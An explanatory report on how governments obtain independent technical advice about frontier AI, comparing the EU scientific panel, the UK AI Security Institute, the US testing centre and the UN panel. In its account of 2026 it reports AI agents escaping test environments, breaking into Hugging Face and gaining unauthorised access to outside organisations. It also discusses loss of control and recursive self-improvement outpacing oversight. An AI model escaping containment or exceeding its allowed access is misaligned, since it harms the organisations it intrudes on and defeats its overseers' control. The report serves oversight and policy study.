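# Independent technical advice to governments on frontier AI: how advisory bodies, panels and courts can be designed

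## What independent technical advice is, and why governments seek it on frontier AI

Independent technical advice on frontier AI is expert assessment that a government gets from people outside the companies that build the systems, and that the government is free to reject. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. A few companies make these models and hold most of the technical knowledge about them. Since 2023, governments have tried to narrow this knowledge gap with state testing institutes, expert panels and international scientific reports.

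When Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, he found that a science department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. The taskforce's first progress report warned that AI companies risked "marking their own homework" without tests by a neutral third party (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

Suppose a minister learns that a company plans to release a new model within weeks. She needs to know whether the model can carry out a serious attack on a computer network without a skilled person steering it. If it can, she might ask for a delay, limit who may use the model, or warn hospitals and electricity companies to prepare. But the developer has run most of the tests, keeps the records and controls access to the model.

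Officials in Washington faced a similar decision in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government had its own testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre seems to have tested the models days before they went offline. According to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests had little influence on the outcome, which came from a contest among officials and business leaders with influence over the president.

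### Advising, testing, auditing and regulating

Four activities surround a question like the minister's, and people often use the words interchangeably.

Researchers test a model by removing many of the public version's restrictions, giving the model a mock network to break into, and counting how often it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of Hogarth's team, tests models in much this way, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

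Auditing compares a company's conduct with a standard. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the attack tests it claims to have run and switched on the safeguards it promised. A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would make frontier companies hire a licensed auditor, though Transformer notes that it would not force them to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

Regulating means using legal power to permit, restrict or punish. AISI has no such power and neither approves nor bans models.

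Advice is a technical assessment given to someone who has to make a decision, sometimes with options or a recommendation. An adviser uses the test results, the audit and any other available evidence to answer the minister's question, including the parts that no test settles, such as how closely the mock network resembles a real one or what a criminal group could add to the model's own skills.

One organisation can do several of these things at once, and one role can affect how it performs another. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, lists the centre's duties on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include evaluating models for national-security risks, serving as industry's main point of contact in government, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.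 That last duty gives the centre some reason to prefer reassuring results when it evaluates American models.

### Where the assessment ends and the decision begins

A technical assessment is a finding about what a system can do, how likely a harm is or how well a safeguard works. Suppose testers tell a minister that a model took control of a mock network in 6 of 20 attempts (an invented figure). Experts can use that result to estimate the model's chances against a hospital network monitored by staff. They will disagree, but about facts. Whether the country should accept that risk in return for earlier access to a useful product is a value judgment, and security researchers have no better claim to make it than anyone else.

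A simple calculation separates the adviser's job from the minister's. Let *p* be the probability that the model can carry out the attack, *L* the harm from letting through a model that can, and *C* the harm from holding back a model that cannot. Holding back has the lower expected harm when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). The adviser can estimate *p* and help to estimate the damage and delay that go into *L* and *C*, but how much weight to give each is a political choice. A minister who thinks a missed attack is nine times as bad as a needless delay should hold the model back whenever *p* exceeds 10%, while one who thinks them equally bad should do so only when *p* exceeds 50%. If the adviser estimates *p* at 25%, the first minister should hold the model back and the second should let it through.

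In practice the line is less clear, because advisers seldom give only a number. If the probability is 25%, "the model probably cannot do this" and "we cannot rule this out" are both true, but the minister will take the first as permission and the second as a warning. The word "serious" in her question also involves a choice, because somebody has to decide whether a day's outage at a regional bank counts.

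Existing bodies differ in how strictly they separate evidence from policy judgement. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's accompanying release from December 2025. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has been less strict. When the UN (2026) announced the panel's preliminary report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio made a claim about evidence, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the same release, his co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that the risks "are too high", which is a judgement about how much risk to accept. She may well be right, but a government with other priorities could reject her statement without disputing any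 of the panel's findings.

Advice is non-binding when the recipient is legally free to decide otherwise, though the law may still require her to reply or give reasons. The main argument for keeping advice non-binding is that the decision involves weighing competing considerations, and voters can remove a minister who does this badly but not an adviser.

### What every design has to settle

Any arrangement for answering the minister has to settle six matters, in roughly this order.

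1. Who may ask. The minister can put the question herself, but a busy or reluctant minister may never do so. Some advisers therefore have an own-initiative power, the right to take up a question that nobody has asked them. The European Union's scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

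2. Who answers. AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, by the count in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Permanent staff can start work the same day. Outside experts with other jobs may cover more fields, but somebody has to convene them.

3. What evidence they see. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct although the agent made a huge mistake on the way, and only the full record of its steps would reveal it, he said in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The same holds for the minister's model: one that failed to break in may have stopped a single step short.

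4. How they reach a finding. A group can vote, look for consensus or set out its disagreements, and it also has to choose its test methods. Institutes in different countries use different ones. Some critics conclude that such tests cannot show a model to be safe or unsafe, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports.

5. Who receives it. The finding can go to the minister alone, to the developer, to parliament or to everyone. The Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, by Transformer's account, though NIST still lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out that month. Even the rules of testing can stay private: the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

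6. What the recipient must do next. The law can demand nothing at all, a reply by a deadline, or published reasons for departing from the advice.

A single gap can make an advisory body ineffective, even if it is strong in other respects. In the Mythos case, the American centre had skilled staff and had apparently run its tests, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to it.

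### Why frontier AI is hard to advise on

The American road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data. Testers of an unreleased AI model, by contrast, need the developer's permission to access it.

AISI gets that permission through voluntary agreements, whose limits became clear in 2026. In a September letter, the institute wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1, one of the company's models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter and also relays a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that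 a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes an outright American block on foreign testers, but ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. Even if that was the only model withheld, a British minister who asked about it in September could not have had an answer from her own testers, however good they were.

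Another difficulty is that AI capabilities can change substantially between reports. In the December 2025 release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks grow about 2.8 times longer between one annual report and the next, and the growth is probably faster for the models of late 2026. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full one for 2027. The Indian Express reported that AISI disclosed in August that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. By October, the institute had moved on to Gemini 4 Argon. The UN panel says that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it is clear, they may be too late to act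 on it.

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, agrees that AI capabilities are advancing faster than any institution can characterise them, but he proposes a slower body. About fourteen resident scholars, with $12 million a year, would work out basic concepts over a decade or more, as the RAND Corporation once did for nuclear strategy. They would not need access to companies' models because they would study how companies and states behave. This seems a sensible use of money, but it would not help the minister, who needs an answer about one model this month.

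Much of the experience needed to advise on frontier AI comes from working at the companies, so a government that wants competent advisers ends up recruiting from the firms it wants to assess. These appointments can go badly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of the American centre. Transformer reports that antipathy to Anthropic was part of the reason. Companies also help develop the tests that governments use. Scale AI developed a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI and ran about 30 frontier models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

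The EU bars members of its expert panel from being employees or contractors of a model provider during their term and makes their declarations of interest public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule does not cover earlier jobs. If it did, fewer people who have worked on such models would be eligible. Groups outside government also face suspicion about their ties to industry. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleges that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI harms.

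Independence here means freedom from both the companies being assessed and the government receiving the advice, in appointments, money, evidence and publication. An adviser can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the La Nación text fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both views are plausible after the Mythos episode.

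### The main bodies at the end of 2026

The table lists five bodies a government could turn to. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the membership of the EU panel on 1 June. The American centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. La Nación puts its annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer includes a government loan and puts it at $15 million, slightly more than one-sixth. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80–90 million.

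| Body | Founder | Legal basis | Size | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Article 68 of the EU AI Act; Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | 60 experts on two-year terms | Advice to the AI Office and national authorities; formal alerts | European Commission; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, 2023 | Part of the science department; no regulatory powers | Roughly 100 staff | Test results for developers and government; public trends report | The Star; Eastern Eye |
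| US centre (CAISSI) | US Commerce Department, 2023 | Part of NIST; no statute defines its duties | Less than a third of AISI's staff | Model evaluations, few of them public since June 2026; guidance for industry | Transformer; NIST |
| UN scientific panel | United Nations | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | Preliminary report in 2026, full report due in 2027; thematic briefs | UN |
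| International AI Safety Report | Governments in the AI summit series that began in 2023 | None; more than 30 countries back it | Over 100 experts | Recurring scientific report, latest edition 2026 | Wallsten |

The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill in June that would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the American centre. For now, the EU panel is the only one of the five with duties and powers defined in legislation.

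## An expert panel inside a regulator: the European Union's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel gets its powers from the AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024. Article 68 provides for the panel, and Article 90 lets it send the AI Office a formal warning, known as a qualified alert, about a general-purpose AI model. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Its twenty articles specify who may sit on the panel, how many members must agree before it can act, and how quickly the AI Office must deal with what it receives.

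Most of the panel's work is more routine than sending warnings. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, members advise the AI Office on how to evaluate and classify general-purpose models, and they support the national authorities that police AI products. Companies give their views through a separate Advisory Forum, which also includes academics and civil society groups.

### Who sits on the panel, and on what terms

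The Commission sets the number of seats for each two-year term, up to a maximum of 60, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives. The Commission chose the full 60. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's notice, and had until 14 September 2025 to apply. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel* dates the panel's establishment to 1 June 2026, more than eight months after that deadline.

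The delay mattered because the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that it would do so because its own full investigative powers would start only a year later. The panel was not in place for ten of those twelve months.

At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries gets a seat if a suitable candidate applies, and none gets more than three. The European Commission lists 60 members, of whom 49 are EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have reached the limit of three. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the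 United Kingdom and the United States. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel.

The quotas are based on experts' nationality rather than where they work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*; the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. This probably helps the panel, because it can recruit Europeans who went abroad to work on advanced AI. The drawback of the cap is that a fourth German specialist has to wait on the reserve list, however good she is.

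Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers applies to the expert but not to her employer, so a researcher may be eligible even if her laboratory has a contract to test a company's models. She would probably have to mention the contract in her public declaration of interests, which covers anything that could reasonably look like a conflict, including the circumstances of close relatives. Before the selection, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, which proposed that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider the conflicted ones for the Advisory Forum instead of the panel.

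Under the European Commission's regulation, panel members earn a fee for leading or contributing to a task only if the AI Office requested it. An expert who spends a month drafting an alert on her own initiative can claim travel and perhaps subsistence expenses, but no fee.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, handles requests from national authorities, and proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which a majority of members must adopt. Members recommend a chair and a vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium.

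The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations online "without undue delay", along with the panel's opinions and recommendations. It may hold back an opinion that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define those interests, so the last exception could be broad.

### A qualified alert, step by step

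Suppose the minister with the question about network attacks serves in an EU government. She cannot put the question to the panel herself, but her country's market surveillance authority, which checks that AI products comply with the Act, can ask the AI Office for the panel's help. The authority must show that it needs the help for its own surveillance work, which could be difficult because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a panel member as rapporteur to lead the task, along with two contributors.

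Panel members may also decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative. Under the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, they must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions concern how capable the model is, and the evidence for them can include its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of users.

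The minister's question belongs under the first ground. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, since an expert who thinks there is a 25% chance that the model can carry out the attack could honestly say that she suspects it. "Concrete identifiable" is harder to satisfy. The members would have to describe a particular kind of attack and explain how it could affect the Union, and a general worry about powerful models would not be enough.

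Under Article 90(3), the alert must give a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

The panel then votes on whether to send the alert. The European Commission's regulation requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, rather than of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure may, however, allow a silence procedure, which counts members who do not object as agreeing. Because members are busy and have other jobs, whether the panel adopts this procedure could decide whether an urgent alert goes out. The regulation has no method for combining members' differing estimates, so the vote settles only whether to send the alert.

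The panel sends the alert through a secure online interface, where it can later correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. It may ask for more information before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

At the end of the two weeks the AI Office either launches measures or closes the alert. The measures come from three articles of the Act:

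- Under Article 91, the Commission can require the company to hand over documents and information.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, including members of the panel.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

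An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The company must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

Before it launches a measure, the AI Office informs the AI Board. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then picks a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measure. The panel's experts therefore stay involved after sending their warning if the case goes forward.

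An alert does not oblige the Commission to take any of these measures. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Recital 163, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*), but a recital cannot turn the permission in Article 90 into a duty.

The AI Office also has a weaker duty to explain itself when it closes an alert than when it refuses a smaller request. It must give reasons if it refuses a national authority's request for an expert's help or the panel's request for company documents. If 31 experts warn that a model is dangerous and the AI Office decides to do nothing, the regulation requires it only to close the alert, although in other fields EU courts have expected institutions to justify departing from scientific advice. The AI Office has to inform the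 AI Board about alerts that lead to measures, but not about those it closes.

### Getting evidence out of a company

Much of what the minister needs to know is in the developer's test records, which the panel cannot demand directly. Its rapporteur has to ask the AI Office, and at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. Under the European Commission's regulation, the request must show that the rapporteur could not do the task without the information, and that it covers no more than the task needs. The second condition is hard to show when nobody on the panel has seen the documents.

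The AI Office again has two weeks to weigh the request against the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the formal request to the company. The rapporteur must then promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it safe. The AI Office can still deny her access if it foresees a data-security risk. It reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions.

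| Step | Support it needs | Deadline for the AI Office | Must the AI Office explain a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a national authority | None on the panel; the authority applies | Two weeks | Yes, to the authority |
| Request for company information | Rapporteur and 20 of 60 members | Two weeks | Yes, to the panel |
| Qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | Two weeks | No |

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents. If those documents held the main evidence for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members in the majority would have to vote for it based on three colleagues' account of that evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it weakens the case for a large panel, because most of the 60 experts could not check the evidence for mistakes.

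Members who start an alert themselves may also be unable to get company information. Only a rapporteur can ask for it, and the panel does not choose its own rapporteurs. Under one article of the regulation, the Commission appoints them, while another refers to an appointment by the secretariat. Neither specifies who appoints one when members begin a task on their own initiative. The AI Office could resolve this by agreeing to a rapporteur whenever the panel wants one. Otherwise, the experts could still issue an alert about any model, but only with public information and whatever else they could find.

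The panel's one other way of gathering evidence is a public hearing with outside parties, which a company could decline to attend. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions.

The procedure may be too slow for the minister's model, which is due out within weeks. The AI Office can spend two weeks on the information request and another two on the alert. The company also needs time to reply, and the experts need time to read, write and vote. An alert based on published test results would be much quicker, and could perhaps lead to a decision in under a month. The panel is better suited to models already on the market, where a warning after two months can still be of some use.

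### What the panel did in 2026

The panel's first serious work followed a series of accidents. Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had acquired its enforcement powers on 2 August (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin.

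On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, met the panel for a special session on these incidents, which the Commission describes as cases of loss of control. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

By then the AI Office had already sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Virkkunen told the panel. She later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. About ten companies received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright, she said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and some were Chinese.

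Panel members contributed afterwards by supplying questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety practices.

These questions closely match a second round that Virkkunen described to journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office sent that round on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The experts' questions therefore most likely went into the November letters. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* attributes the earlier,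 broader requests to the panel's advice as well. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Virkkunen was already describing those requests when she opened the October meeting.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* called the panel one of Europe's "most influential digital governance bodies" before it had any members. So far, the Commission has made public only one modest effect of the panel on an official decision, the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. This account comes from the Commission, which has an interest in showing that it uses its experts, and there is no way to tell which questions the AI Office would have asked anyway.

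The November letters also showed that the AI Office's own information was incomplete. Companies must report serious incidents to it, and Virkkunen told ECO that they had done so. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Even with better access to the AI Office's files, the panel would not have had a complete record.

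On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission invited them to propose further topics "for discussion with the AI Office".

No qualified alert from the panel had become public by late November. The panel may have had no need to issue one. The Commission can request information from a company without an alert and was already doing so, so an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have given the Commission powers it was already using. The panel may also have sent an alert that nobody announced. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either.

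### Does the Act reach a model before its release?

The summer's incidents raised a legal problem that also affects the minister. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing at the time. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore conclude the Act did not apply to them.

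The Commission partly disagrees. According to Punto Informatico, one of its officials told reporters that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. That reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to the same article. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The same sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

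According to the official, the minister's model would be beyond the Commission's reach while it stayed in the laboratory and did not misbehave. The panel could study the published evidence about the model and advise the AI Office. But a formal alert that led to an evaluation or a restriction would have to overcome the objection that, in law, no general-purpose AI model existed yet. The minister wanted an answer before the release, which is when the Commission's powers are most open to challenge.

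### Independence from the companies and from the Commission

The panel is better protected from AI companies than from the Commission, which it advises. Companies do not choose its members, pay them for panel work, or have a say in whether it issues an alert. The Commission appoints the members and the chair, assigns the tasks, and pays for those the AI Office requests. Through the AI Office, it also helps run the secretariat and controls which company documents the experts may read. The Commission decides who gets a second term, which gives members who want one some reason not to displease it.

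The conflict rules do little about this, because the specific ban covers ties to providers, not to the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, one of the panel's Italian members, has become Lead Scientific Adviser. If that post is inside the AI Office, as the title suggests, he would both advise the office and vote on whether to send it a warning. One vote in 60 seldom matters, but the regulation doesn't limit how many panel members can hold such posts.

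The best argument on the other side is the panel's power to act on its own initiative. Thirty-one members can send the AI Office a warning without anyone's permission, and the AI Office must then make a decision about it. The Commission cannot dismiss an expert for an unwelcome opinion, because its regulation limits the grounds for dismissal to matters such as conflicts of interest and breaches of confidentiality. The poor pay has at least one advantage, in that most members work at universities and do not depend on the panel for a living. The public declarations also help, mainly against company influence, because journalists and other researchers can look for ties that the secretariat missed.

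The events of 2026 barely tested these arrangements, because the Commission was already pursuing the two companies that worried the panel. That could change. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses, and formal investigations could add to the tension, as Newsit notes. If a later Commission received an alert about an American model and wanted to avoid a trade dispute, the regulation would allow it to close the alert within two weeks without giving the panel any reasons. It would have no clear duty to tell the AI Board or the public that the alert had existed. The experts who had voted for the alert could object in general terms, but confidentiality obligations would prevent them from publishing the company documents that had persuaded them.

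## Government testing institutes as advisers

The EU's experts need the AI Office's consent before they can read a company's documents. A state testing institute avoids much of this procedure, because the government employs the testers, the developer lets them run the model, and the results go straight to ministers. Britain and the United States both have such institutes. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, and no statute protects either from a government that dislikes its findings.

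### One assessment, from access to briefing

A government testing institute cannot start testing a model until the developer agrees to provide it. In May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before and after release, allow testing in classified settings, and let evaluators from other parts of government take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

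Developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to attack a network that it could break into. Testers who saw only refusals would learn something about the safeguards, but very little about what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals.

The testers then build the mock network, connect the model to software that lets it enter commands, and decide how many attempts to run and how much computing time to allow for each. All of these choices affect the result. A model that fails with one hour of computing might succeed with ten, so a low score can reflect too little computing time rather than a weak model.

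In the invented example from earlier, a model took control of the network in 6 of 20 attempts. The observed success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If the testers ran 200 attempts and saw 60 successes, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%, but this would take ten times the computing, and the minister has only a few weeks.

The success rate is also different from *p*, which in the minister's calculation is the probability that the model can carry out the attack at all. Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *r* at 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of a break-in.

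If the model fails all 20 attempts, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 14%. At 14%, an attacker with five attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A minister who is told that the model failed every time should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made.

Real attacks will not follow this arithmetic exactly. Hospital staff might notice the first failed attempt and lock the intruder out, or a skilled person working with the model might rescue an attempt that the model would have failed alone. Someone has to judge how much these differences matter, and testers who do so are acting as advisers.

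The developer, the minister and the public receive different amounts of detail. The developer needs enough detail to fix the weakness. The minister needs the finding, its uncertainty and perhaps intelligence about who might use such a model. The public gets the least, since a full record of a successful attack would help criminals and could expose trade secrets. Testers can still publish much without either risk, as AISI did in August 2026 when it disclosed the unauthorised actions of agents in its cyber tests.

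### The letter to the prime minister

A testing institute can also give the head of government advice that is not based on any single test. On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. AISI published the letter that afternoon at Burnham's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

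The passages he read out appear in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this practice was accelerating. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to the Politico account in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, and that no reliable evidence showed existing safety methods could control substantially more powerful systems.

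This is a different kind of advice from a test result. The directors were candid about their uncertainty, but in the quoted passages they gave no probability, and a minister cannot compare "could" with a threshold of 10% or 50%. They were probably right not to invent a number, because nobody has a mock version of recursive self-improvement that could be run 20 times to estimate one. Burnham could use their warning to set priorities, but not to decide about a particular model.

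Andy Burnham gave AI a higher priority after the letter arrived. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times commentary quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. But a cyber attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions only days before the letter arrived, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Tom Ough, a commentator The Week also quotes, credits both the attack and the letter with the change. It is hard to tell what the letter would have achieved alone.

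### What the British institute can demand

AISI has no legal power to demand anything from developers. Its access to models dates from the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where companies agreed to submit new models for testing and Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Within six months, MPs were worried that some companies were not keeping the agreement. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and report its reasons. Naming would have been a mild penalty, but it would have shown Parliament which models the institute had been unable to test.

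In January 2025 a new government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The stated purpose was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Even if ministers had kept the promise, the institute might have become more secure without gaining any right to access developers' models.

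A month later they instead renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated its remit on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change helped the minister with the network question, since more of the staff would work on problems like hers, but a colleague concerned about discrimination by AI systems lost a possible adviser. No statute defined the institute's duties, so ministers could make the change with an announcement.

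By September 2026 there was still no statute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, pointed out that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of dangerous ones (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

The voluntary system had worked fairly well until then. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports. Mythos 5.1 was an exception in September, but by October AISI again had access to major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

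A right of access in British law would help if a company were reluctant to share its model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and most developers would probably accept that to keep their British customers. The law would do less if the US government told an American company not to share its model, because the company would have to break one country's law or leave Britain, the smaller market. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warned in July that Britain could lose access to important technologies "at the whim of its partners". The warning was about technology in general, but it also applies to AISI's tests.

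### The Commons proposal for a separate regulator

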